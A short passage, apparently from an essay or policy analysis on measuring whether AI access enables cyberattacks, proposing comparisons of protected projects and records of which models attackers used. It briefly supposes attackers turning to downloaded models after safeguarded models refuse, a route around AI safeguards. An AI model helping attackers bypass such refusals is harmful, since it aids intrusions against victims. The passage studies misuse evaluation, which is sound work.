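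Anthropic chose its projects because they were important, and attackers also prefer important targets, so comparing these projects with others would require careful matching. Investigators could also record which models attackers used. If most attackers had downloaded a model after safeguarded models refused to help, then lack of access had been holding them back. Disclosures of flaws would be a poor substitute for either kind of evidence.

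The comparison would work best for break-ins by criminals, because victims notice missing money. An intelligence agency that broke into a rival's command network would try to leave no trace, so the count might leave out the break-ins that matter most for strategic stability.
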